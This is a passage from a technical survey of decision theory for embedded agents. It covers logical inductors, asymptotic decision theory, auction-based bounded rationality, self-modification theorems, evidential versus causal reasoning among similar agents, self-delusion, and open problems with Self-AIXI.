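If b is 0, the agent has no use for the prediction and takes the $10. If b is 1, nothing it does now changes what it would do if b were 0, so it takes the $10 again. It always ends up with $10. An agent that took the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 would get $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who avoid revealing that they know a secret by behaving the same way when they don't know one.

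An agent that could foresee this problem before learning b would want to commit to the better policy or replace its decision rule. To choose that policy without a commitment, it would have to be updateless about computations, deciding as if it had not yet learned the result of a calculation. A Bayesian agent can return to its prior, the beliefs it held before any observation, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior. Demski and colleagues note that its early prices can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent.

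*Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, proposes a partial repair for both obstacles. The agent runs its market briefly and uses the prices to choose a policy for responding to the market's later prices. It then runs the market for longer and follows the policy. The agent explores among policies instead of actions. The short-run market can't predict this exploration, so it gets useful data from it. Other agents who think for longer can predict it, so the data shows what happens when others can predict the agent's policy.

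In a prisoner's dilemma, one such policy is to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the estimated probability that the other player cooperates. An opponent who foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that the policy benefits it.

The drawback is that a poorly informed market makes the most important decision. The market has to run long enough to choose sensibly but stop early enough for others to predict its choice, and the post gives no rule for when to stop. According to the post, the prisoner's dilemma policy also does not work against every opponent. Evidential and causal agents built on logical inductors would defect against it, and a shrewder opponent might refuse to cooperate until the agent adopted a more generous policy.

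### Asymptotic decision theory

A more radical repair stops conditioning on the agent's output. In asymptotic decision theory, the agent has a finite list of models called embedders. Each is a program, possibly with random elements, that takes an agent's choice as input and returns a utility. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, posted in 2018, describes how the agent uses them:

1. For each embedder, the agent asks its logical inductor what utility the embedder would return if given the agent's own choice. It discards the embedder if this differs from the utility it expects in the real world by more than a small margin, which shrinks over time. The post calls this test a reality filter.
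2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the utility of an agent that always picks the best-looking strategy in that embedder.
3. It adopts the embedder with the highest estimate and uses the strategy that looks best there.

In the $5 and $10 problem, one embedder might return the value of the chosen bill, while another returns $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill. An agent that always takes the $5 cannot tell them apart by experience. But the highest value is $10 under the first embedder and only $5 under the second, so the agent adopts the first and takes the $10. If it then did not receive $10, the embedder would fail the filter. The agent therefore does not need forced exploration. It can also learn what an embedder returns for an unchosen action, because that value is a program's output on a specified input, and the market eventually gets evidence about such outputs.

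The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is weaker than the agent. In this case, an exploring agent learns to take both boxes because the predictor fails to predict its random choices. The correct embedder puts a strategy such as "always take one box" into both the prediction and the choice, so the agent evaluates this strategy as earning $1,000,000.

Optimism requires the list of embedders to be finite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and the nth embedder in an infinite list returns a shock for the first n presses and a reward for every later one. However many shocks the agent has received, some embedder still returns a reward for the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also treats each decision separately, with no planning of action sequences, and its agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

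The 2018 post disproves a theorem in the original paper, which stated that an agent picking the best-looking strategy in an embedder does at least as well as every fixed strategy on its list. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes she expects such an agent to leave, and one of the boxes is shiny and itself worth $10 to the agent. The agent eventually takes each box about half the time and averages about $5 a round. Always taking the plain box would have earned about $500 a round, because the predictor would still be predicting the original agent and would put the money in the plain box about half the time.

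The post excludes such problems with a condition called "regret-free" and conjectures that asymptotic decision theory performs well when every embedder satisfies it. The post leaves the conjecture open and suggests that it is false. One possible counterexample is a game of chicken against an exact copy, where each player can go straight or swerve. One embedder substitutes a strategy for both players, while another substitutes it for only one and leaves the agent itself as the opponent. The two agree about what happens when the agent makes its actual choice, so both pass the filter. But the second embedder can assign a high payoff to going straight while the opponent swerves, and pursuing that payoff leads to crashes.

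### Hypotheses that bid for control

The previous repairs all try to give the agent correct values for actions it does not take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use such values. Its agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite set of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. The theory does not define a reward for the other options.

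They motivate this with a problem in which the first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would face the self-prediction loop again, because it would know its own choice and always prefer the option it did not choose. But the agent can never receive the payoff of 1, because it would have to take the second option while its program chose the first.

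In place of a probability distribution, the agent has a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent chooses among them by auction:

1. Every hypothesis has an amount of wealth, which starts at 0. It receives a small allowance each round. The allowances of each hypothesis add up to infinity over time, but the average amount paid out per round to all hypotheses together shrinks to zero.
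2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
3. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually gets.

In the $5 and $10 problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1, suppose hypothesis P recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, while hypothesis Q recommends the $10 and promises 1. Once P can afford to bid 0.5, it wins every round until Q's allowances bring Q's wealth above 0.5. Q might then win a round by bidding 0.51, in which case the agent takes the $10 and Q gains 0.49, the reward minus its bid. Q can soon afford to bid 1, and from then on it wins every round and breaks even.

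No hypothesis can prevent this by claiming that the $10 is worthless, because a hypothesis makes promises only about its own recommendation and cannot bet against Q's. In Garrabrant's example, the rich trader could keep the expected value of the $10 low because its bets were never tested.

If the $10 bill were a worthless forgery, Q would lose its bid of 0.51 and have to save up again before the next test. The agent therefore keeps testing promises that might be false, but the shrinking allowances limit its losses from these tests, and the average loss per round goes to zero.

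The allowance also determines how soon the agent tests a hypothesis. In one scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5 from its allowance alone. Dividing by √n instead of n also meets their conditions and cuts this to fewer than 1,000 rounds, but the agent then loses more reward to false promises.

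The auction is one way to satisfy a more general criterion with two parts. First, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must justify rejecting it with tests in which it takes the recommended option. The total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit at the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

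The promises prevent a bias that comes from comparing average rewards alone. Suppose an agent tries the policy "take the best option" only in rounds where the best option pays 0.4, and tries a worse policy only in rounds where it takes an option paying 0.6 when another pays 0.9. The worse policy then has the higher average reward. With promises, the better policy can promise exactly what the best option pays in each round, whether 0.4 or 0.9. It always keeps these promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

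### What the criterion guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several guarantees for agents that meet this criterion with respect to all efficiently computable hypotheses. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives at least some known reward in each round, its average reward is eventually at least the average of those known rewards. In the problem with the fixed reward of 0.5, it therefore learns to take that reward almost always. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, it learns to take one box.

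Similar results cover options with random or apparently random rewards. Suppose the agent can choose between a fixed payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. If the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above 0.5.

In a game between two such agents, each eventually gets at least the amount it could secure with a fixed strategy against the worst possible opponent. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this amount, some pair of agents that meet the criterion will settle into it, at least approximately. Two such agents can therefore learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. The theorem does not show that a typical pair will do so.

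The criterion generally agrees with EDT in problems with predictors, but it does not require the agent to calculate conditional expectations. It also differs from the usual machine learning standard for such problems, which is to minimize regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward of the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues reject that standard because minimizing regret can mean choosing the lower reward. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always two-boxes gets 0.25 and has no regret.

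These results describe only the long run, and the agent doesn't consider how its choice affects later decisions. The guarantee for Newcomb's problem also requires one-boxing to yield a high reward whenever the agent does it, including during tests. If the predictor expects two-boxing and fails to foresee a test, the reward is lower than the hypothesis recommending one-boxing promised, and that hypothesis loses wealth. The theorem then doesn't rule out the agent settling on two-boxing, much as an exploring agent does.

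### Agents that keep their own decision rule

Garrabrant's second obstacle was that an agent might want to replace its own decision rule. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent has no reason to do so. They study idealized updateless agents, which have a prior and can modify their own later choices. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume the problem is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the behavior it produces. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another produces the same behavior without one, for example by having the agent pretend to make the change. Both have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent settles all its future choices in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision.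 Demski and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a powerful agent.

The second theorem covers an agent that chooses separately for each observation, always using its prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first press at the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, red looks better now, even though two greens would pay more. The theorem assumes that such problems don't arise, and shows that the agent then doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the result depends mostly on that assumption.

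In the third theorem, the agent knows that its decision rule will make its later choice, but not what that choice will be. The argument has four steps:

1. Consider a self-modification that forces the agent to take action x later. By fairness, it is worth the same as pretending to modify itself and then taking x anyway.
2. Taking x later is worth no more than taking the best available action later.
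3. The agent expects its own rule to do at least as well as that best action.
4. Leaving the rule alone is therefore at least as good as forcing x.

Step 3 depends on the strong assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choice, or overestimates it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also allows each self-modification to change only one later choice, and still requires that the agent's separate choices fit together.

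All three theorems assume a prior that the agent can reason with freely. For a computationally limited agent, Demski and colleagues would like to use something similar to a logical inductor, but this brings back the problem that its early beliefs are arbitrary. They want the agent to ignore what it has learned only when doing so is useful, as in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin has an unknown bias, with all values equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair.

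Extending this to calculations requires defining what an agent observes when it learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire list of prices as the observation. But on any given day, a statement that spells out the whole list is much longer than the statements the market has seriously priced. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat adjusts the prices of these very long statements so that each day's change in beliefs becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list. His conditions still permit a market that assigns probability one to its prices never changing, so that any actual change would have probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the long statements would make an updateless rule workable for such agents.

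## Whether an agent's own actions should count as evidence

All four constructions let an agent condition on its own actions, but whether it should is disputed. Defenders of conditioning argue that an agent that resembles others can learn about them from its own behavior. Critics reply that because an agent chooses its actions, it shouldn't draw conclusions from them, just as someone who turns a barometer's needle by hand shouldn't expect the weather to change.

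### A prisoner's dilemma with similar players

Suppose that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3, and mutual defection pays each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. An EDT agent then calculates:

value of cooperating = p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

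value of defecting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

The agent cooperates when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which is true when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

A CDT agent instead assigns the same probability q to the other player cooperating, whichever move it makes itself. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better by 1 + q. The CDT agent therefore defects against everyone, including an exact copy of itself.

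### Learning that another player is similar

The calculation takes p as given, but a learning agent has to derive it from its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents are often similar. AI systems may come from the same base model, organisms share genes, and agents that develop separately may arrive at the same solution to a problem. An agent whose hypotheses cover both itself and other agents can use its own behavior to predict theirs, even in situations where it has never seen them act.

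They measure this similarity by comparing the prior weight of a policy π and an environment ν together with their separate weights:

similarity = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and an environment takes 1,500, but the environment contains a copy of the policy, so one program of 1,600 bits can describe both. If the weights are 2 to the power of minus these lengths, the similarity is 1,000 + 1,500 − 1,600 = 900 bits. The agent's total expected prediction error, measured by a logarithmic score, is then at most 1,600 bits if it has joint beliefs about itself and its environment, and at most 2,500 bits if it has separate beliefs about each.

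Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are only upper limits, and that some priors with high similarity give exactly the same forecasts as separate beliefs. They also prove that joint beliefs never predict worse on average, but that average weights the possible worlds by the joint prior itself, so the result does not show that the prior suits the actual world.

They illustrate the learning process with two identical agents who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. The agents do not know that they are identical. Each gives a prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other player's policy is an independent draw from a pool of policies. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have made the agent's moves so far. If the two players have always made the same moves, then

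P(copy | history) = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

The factor m appears because one policy has to fit the history if the players are copies, but two have to fit it if they are independent. The agent's next move doesn't change the probability that the players are copies. With the payoffs in their example (3, 2, 1 and 0), cooperating is better exactly when that probability exceeds 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold of 5/7 for p corresponds to a 3/7 probability of a copy, if an unrelated player cooperates half the time.

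The table uses α = 0.2 and made-up values of m.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

After three rounds, both agents always cooperate, because m cannot rise again. If the other player were not a copy, the first round in which their moves differed would rule out the copy hypothesis, and the agent would go back to defecting.

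However, cooperation depends on the prior. If policies that always defect against a defector make up 30% of the pool, m never falls below 0.3 while both players defect. The probability that the other player is a copy therefore never exceeds 0.45, so the two identical agents defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a preference for short descriptions supports a large α, because a world with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity. But they compare one world of each kind, while α is the total weight of the worlds with copies, and there are far more worlds with two different agents. If it takes five extra bits to specify that the second player runs the same program as the first, α might be about 1/32. The agents would then cooperate only after m fell below 1/31.

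### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players would keep their strategies if one player changed its own. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption for agents that treat their own moves as evidence. They define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy has the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs, when it conditions on each action it considers.
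2. Each agent's beliefs about what will happen match what the players' policies actually produce. In the approximate version, the probability of any event may be off by at most ε.

Suppose two copies of an agent play once, and each believes that both will cooperate with probability 0.99 and that both will defect with probability 0.01. Conditional on its own action, each agent is then certain that the other does the same. With the payoffs from the first example, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium because the agents' beliefs are off by only 0.01. Mutual defection is also one if the agents believe that their moves are independent.

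The main convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which every player sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. Suppose each agent's prior gives every action a positive probability and has a grain of truth. Then for any ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. The agents always choose the best policy according to their beliefs, so they meet the equilibrium's first condition from the start. The grain of truth makes their forecasts converge to the actual probabilities, which ensures the equilibrium's second condition.

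The grain of truth is a strong assumption here because of the self-prediction loop. It holds in the example with two copies because the pool contains every policy that defects for some number of rounds and then always cooperates, which is how the agents behave. For more general agents, Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable priors exist, using either reflective oracles or their own construction, the reflective universal inductor.

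The theorem does not determine whether the agents cooperate. A second concept, the embedded equilibrium, replaces each agent's private beliefs with a shared "dependency distribution", which specifies what the other players would do if an agent made a move that it never makes. Agents with identical priors converge to approximate embedded equilibria. If the players are independent under the dependency distribution, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium, and if they are copies, mutual cooperation is one too. But the distribution has to come from nature or a designer, and causal and evidential decision theorists would disagree about which one is appropriate.

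### Causal agents and Nash equilibria

Suppose CDT agents with a reflective oracle play against each other. Each agent uses a single oracle query, as before, to compare its actions while holding the other players' programs fixed. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to these queries satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle.

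In the first prisoner's dilemma above, dividing the payoffs by 5 gives utilities between 0 and 1. The comparison program then outputs "defect" with probability

((1 + q) / 5 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 + q / 10

This is above 1/2 for every q, so the oracle must make both agents defect, even if they are identical. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The oracle must make both players choose each side half the time, since either player could exploit an opponent who did anything else. When a game has several equilibria, each corresponds to some reflective oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

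This result supports CDT to the extent that one wants to recover classical game theory. Game theory normally starts from a list of players, whereas these agents treat other players as an ordinary part of the world and still reach a Nash equilibrium. But the result depends on replacing one agent's output while holding the other programs fixed, which an evidential theorist rejects. Two identical CDT agents also get a payoff of only 1 each, when they could have had 3.

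A causal agent can also cooperate if it has the wrong model of the world. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, the agents keep beliefs only about their environments, and one possible environment copies the agent's move. If this environment has prior weight α, the agents learn to cooperate under the same condition on α as the evidential agents. They believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. This is false because the moves are simultaneous, but nothing they observe contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues find this belief harder to justify than the belief that the other player is a copy. Still, we cannot tell which theory an agent follows from its cooperation alone.

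### Past actions and self-delusion

An agent that conditions on its history treats its own past actions as evidence, along with its observations. Ortega and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the Foundations* that it should treat its actions as interventions instead. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value gives no evidence about its usual causes.

Suppose that a prize is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. An expert who has had a reliable hint points to the correct door 90% of the time. We train a model on records of what the expert does, then let it act without the hint. The model imitates the expert by sampling an action, and happens to point left. If it treats this action as evidence, Bayes's rule gives

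P(prize is on the left | pointed left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The model's confidence that the prize is on the left has risen from 50% to 90%, though it has received no information about the prize's location. If it samples another action, it points left with probability 0.82, and pointing left raises its confidence to almost 99%. The error can also make a losing bet look favorable. A bet that wins 1 if the prize is on the left and loses 3 otherwise has an expected value of 0.6 at 90% confidence, but −1 at the correct 50%.

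If the model treats its action as an intervention, it ignores how likely the expert would have been to take that action in each state. Its confidence stays at 50% until it observes something relevant.

### When the self-model is correct

The model in this example wrongly believes that its own actions depend on the hint, as the expert's did. If it knew that its action depends only on its history and a random draw, it would assign the action the same probability wherever the prize is. Conditioning on the action would then leave the model's confidence at 50%, as intervening would.

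A learning agent can discover this from feedback. Suppose it plays ten separate rounds, sees the correct door after each, and finds that it pointed to the correct door five times. The probability of this record is about 0.000006 if its actions are those of an informed expert (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵), and about 0.001 if they are random (0.5¹⁰). The feedback therefore favors the hypothesis that its actions are random by a factor of about 165.

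The error bound for a prior with a grain of truth also limits how many bad forecasts the agent makes. If the true process has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the agent's total expected error is at most about 10 bits. Forecasting a 50% event at 90% adds 0.74 bits of expected error, so the agent would make at most about 13 such forecasts on average, counting only those it later checks. This guarantee does not apply to a model whose hypotheses leave out the true source of its actions.

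Treating every past action as an intervention can discard useful evidence. Suppose radiation makes the cleanup robot misbehave 80% of the time, and the robot misbehaves 10% of the time in other rooms. If the robot considers both kinds of room equally likely and then misbehaves, it should become 89% confident that it is in a radioactive room. If it treated its misbehavior as an intervention, it would stay at 50%.

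A correct self-model also changes a standard objection to EDT. In the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues describe, a parasite makes its hosts sick and attracts them to cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected and must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting has a utility of 1 and infection has a utility of −10. In the agent's model, infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%.

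| Action | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Do not pet the kitten | −2 | −5 |

The EDT agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting is evidence of infection, although refusing does nothing to prevent infection. But its model does not describe an EDT agent, which would refuse whether or not it was infected. Suppose the agent knows this, and knows that it has the same small chance of petting the kitten by accident in either state. Petting is then no longer evidence of infection, so the agent pets the kitten, because petting has an EDT value of −4 and refusing has a value of −5. Philosophers call a similar argument the tickle defense of EDT. Everitt and colleagues set the issue aside by assuming that the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter for its decision.

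Even with a correct self-model, conditioning can lead an agent to the worse choice. Suppose that the parasite sometimes overrides the agent's choice, so that 60% of infected agents pet the kitten whatever they select. If the agent always selects not petting, only infected agents ever pet kittens, and it knows this. Its expected payoff is then −9 given petting and about −2.9 given not petting, so it keeps selecting not petting. Yet selecting petting would give it −4 on average, compared with −4.7 for selecting not petting.

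An agent's move can still be evidence about its copy's move when the agent knows its own program. If the agent knows that both run the same program but has not yet worked out what the program does, it can infer the copy's move from its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with two copies, the players' moves are independent given the history under each hypothesis about their policies, so the moves are evidence about each other only because the agent is uncertain which policies the players have.

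### Which actions to condition on

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Let s be a hidden state, such as whether the agent is infected. Their rules differ in the probability they give to s when they forecast the next percept:

- Causal: P(s | h)
- Action-evidential: P(s | h, a)
- Policy-evidential: P(s | h, π), where π is the agent's policy for the rest of its life

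Even the causal rule conditions on the history h, which includes past actions, so it does not prevent the self-delusion described above. Meulemans and colleagues describe a stricter causal rule that updates only on percepts. According to Everitt and colleagues, CDT has only one natural sequential form, because planning to intervene later provides no evidence now.

The one-step evidential rule uses the same probabilities as the action-evidential rule for the present action, but an agent following it predicts its later actions instead of planning them. A sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem shows how the rules differ. The agent first decides whether to pay 4 to see a doctor, who removes any parasite. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but only 20% of the time if it is infected. The chances of petting the kitten are the same as before.

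| Rule | Value of skipping the doctor | First choice | If it meets a kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4.40 | See the doctor | Pets it |
| One-step evidential | −4.82 | See the doctor | Refuses |
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | See the doctor | Refuses |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | Skip the doctor | Refuses |

Under the first three rules, an agent that skips the doctor has a 40% chance of being infected and meeting no kitten. This alone contributes −4 to the value of skipping, the same as the doctor's fee. The rest depends on what the agent expects if it does meet a kitten:

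- The causal agent plans to pet it. The chance of infection is 1/6 once it meets a kitten, so this is worth −0.67.
- The action-evidential agent plans to refuse. Refusing lowers the chance of infection to 1/21, so this is worth −0.48.
- The one-step agent uses the model to predict what it will do, and expects to pet the kitten 30% of the time. This is worth −1.37. In fact it would always refuse, so the prediction is wrong.

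The policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent takes its intention to refuse any kitten as a sign that it is healthy, so it sees less need for a doctor.

This result depends on how the paper formalizes the problem. In its calculation, an infected agent that meets no kitten still takes a second, meaningless action, which agrees with the plan only half the time. Conditioning on the plan therefore halves the weight of the worst outcome. Without the meaningless action, the same formula gives skipping the doctor a value of −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. If the agent instead conditioned on what it would do if it met a kitten, as the verbal explanation suggests, skipping would be worth −2. Conditioning on a policy is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether choices the agent never faces count as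 evidence.

Small changes to a formula can also turn an evidential agent into a causal one. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions with a weighted mixture of policies, so the value of an action a is

sum over π of P(π | h, a) × (value of a if later actions follow π)

Replacing P(π | h, a) with P(π | h) omits the update on the current action. The original Self-AIXI paper contained this error, which Wyeth and colleagues corrected.

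Suppose the agent in their example, who is equally likely to be a habitual saver or a habitual spender, gets a reward that depends on what it does today and tomorrow. Saving on both days pays 3, spending on both pays 1, spending today and saving tomorrow pays 5, and saving today and spending tomorrow pays 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the agent and its future self, in which saving is cooperating. If the agent updates on today's action, saving today is worth 3 and spending is worth 1, so it saves. If it doesn't update, saving is worth 1.5 and spending is worth 3, so it spends.

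### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Everitt and colleagues propose judging decision theories by how much utility they obtain. CDT and EDT each do badly on some of their examples. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The CDT agent signs because it knows it would otherwise two-box, and ends up with $700,000. The EDT agents expect $990,000 without signing. In another version, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. The EDT agents refuse to look, even though looking is free, because they would two-box after seeing the contents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

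These comparisons are fair only if the problem describes how agents that follow each rule behave. Stipulating that 80% of infected agents pet kittens puts an EDT agent at a disadvantage if its own choices never depend on the infection. A better test would run each agent's program in a fully specified world, where a parasite or predictor interacts with the program. There, two EDT agents that know they are copies would get 3 each in the first prisoner's dilemma, and two CDT agents would get 1 each. CDT would do better when the parasite overrides the agent's choices.

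We can also check an agent's forecasts against what happens after it acts. If it points left and then gives a 90% chance that the prize is there, but the prize is there only half the time, it has misunderstood what its actions reveal. This test can detect self-delusion without assuming either theory.

The same test does not settle the case of two copies. If both choose for themselves, their moves always match. If an experimenter replaces one copy's move with a coin flip, they match only half the time. The EDT agent uses the first rate because it describes what happens when the agent itself chooses, while the CDT agent uses the second because it isolates what the move causes. Both rates are accurate, and more data would not change either.

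## How to value actions the agent expects not to take

An agent gets most of its evidence about an action by taking it. It must also value actions it expects never to take, and it may have almost no data about them. The same difficulty produces spurious counterfactuals in proof search and untested bets in logical inductors.

With a universal prior, the agent can always calculate a value without dividing by zero, but the value may be badly wrong. The usual guarantee of accurate forecasts applies only along the history that occurs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a bound that shows how the guarantee weakens for rare actions. Suppose the agent's probability for any future event is off by at most D, and the true probability that it takes some action is p. Its probabilities given that action are then off by at most 2D/p. If D is 0.001, the error is at most 0.004 for an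 action the agent takes half the time. For an action it takes once in a thousand times, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no probability can be off by more than 1.

If the agent never takes an action, a hypothesis that describes the agent perfectly gives that action a probability of zero. Conditioning on the action eliminates this hypothesis, so the action's value depends entirely on hypotheses that are wrong about the agent.

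### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with "sink or swim", an example from a researcher who posts as Diffractor. An agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown.

Suppose staying is worth 0.5, crossing is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that follows the one-step evidential rule predicts what it will do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability q, then

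value of jumping = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

The agent jumps only if q is greater than 0.5. At q = 0.4 it stays, even though it would swim if it jumped, because once it is in the water, swimming is worth 1 and not swimming is worth 0.

Staying on shore does not correct the mistake. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about what happens if it jumps into the water. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.4, it swims, and under the second, which has a weight of 0.6, it sinks. Both hypotheses give it a 1% chance of jumping on any day, so each day on shore has a probability of 0.99 under both and leaves the weights unchanged.

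An agent that plans its later actions avoids this trap. It plans to jump and then swim, values the plan at 1, and jumps. But like AIXI in the radioactive rooms, it cannot represent losing control of its later actions. Suppose the cold water makes the agent sink 60% of the time, whatever it has planned.

| Agent | Payoff if it keeps control in the water | Average payoff if it loses control 60% of the time |
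|---|---|---|
| One-step agent with q = 0.4 | 0.5 (stays) | 0.5 (stays) |
| Agent that plans its later actions | 1 (jumps) | 0.4 (jumps) |

Between these extremes, Meulemans and colleagues define agents that plan k steps ahead and predict their own actions after that. Planning two steps is enough if the agent only has to choose to jump and then to swim. If it has to choose each of ten strokes, it needs to plan 11 steps and assume that it will control all of them.

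Wyeth notes that AIXI can also miss a good option because it believes the option might lead to an inescapable trap. But in sink or swim, the agent knows how the water behaves and is uncertain only about its own behavior.

### The off-policy assumption

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions, eventually does as well as AIXI. They first show that Self-AIXI's choices become nearly the best available at each step, given how it expects to act later. To extend this result to the best overall plan, they assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy".

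The assumption concerns the gap between the best possible value after a history and the value of acting as Self-AIXI's self-model predicts. From some time onward, it requires that

expected gap after the worst next action ≤ (1 + α) × expected gap after the agent's own next action

Here the worst action is the one that leads to the largest gap, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor per step. If the agent's choices are within β of the best one-step choice, the overall gap is less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, this bound is about 0.018.

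Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth and colleagues add that no one has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

Sink or swim supports Wyeth's objection. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 for each step on the first island, including the step on which it jumps. It then gets 1 for every step if it swims and 0 if it sinks. Let γ be 0.9, and scale values so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1:

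- After staying, the best possible value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The agent expects to keep staying, which is worth 0.5, so the gap is 0.45.
- After jumping, the best possible value is 1 and the agent expects q, so the gap is 1 − q.
- The assumption requires the second gap to be less than 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so q must be greater than 0.5.

But the agent jumps exactly when q is greater than 0.5. The assumption therefore holds only if the agent already trusts itself enough to make the right choice. Other values of γ give the same threshold.

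### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition for the one-step agent. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and the agent's prior gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to a correct description of the environment and of the agent's own policy. According to the theorem, for any ε, the agent's policy is worth at most ε less than the best policy if δ is small enough. The agent would only have to assume that it will probably keep following its decision rule, not that it acts optimally.

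Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The gap is in the first lemma, which is supposed to show that the agent never badly underestimates an action. Its proof has two main steps:

1. Split the prior into the correct description, with weight 1 − δ, and everything else, with weight δ. Conclude that the agent's estimate for any action is at most δ below the action's true value, given how the agent will really behave afterward.
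2. Replace the agent's later behavior with the best action at each later step, on the grounds that the agent always picks the action with the highest value.

Wyeth locates the error in step 2. The agent picks the best action only where its estimates are good, and the assumption ensures good estimates only for histories that its own policy can produce. Its estimates may be too low after an action it would not take.

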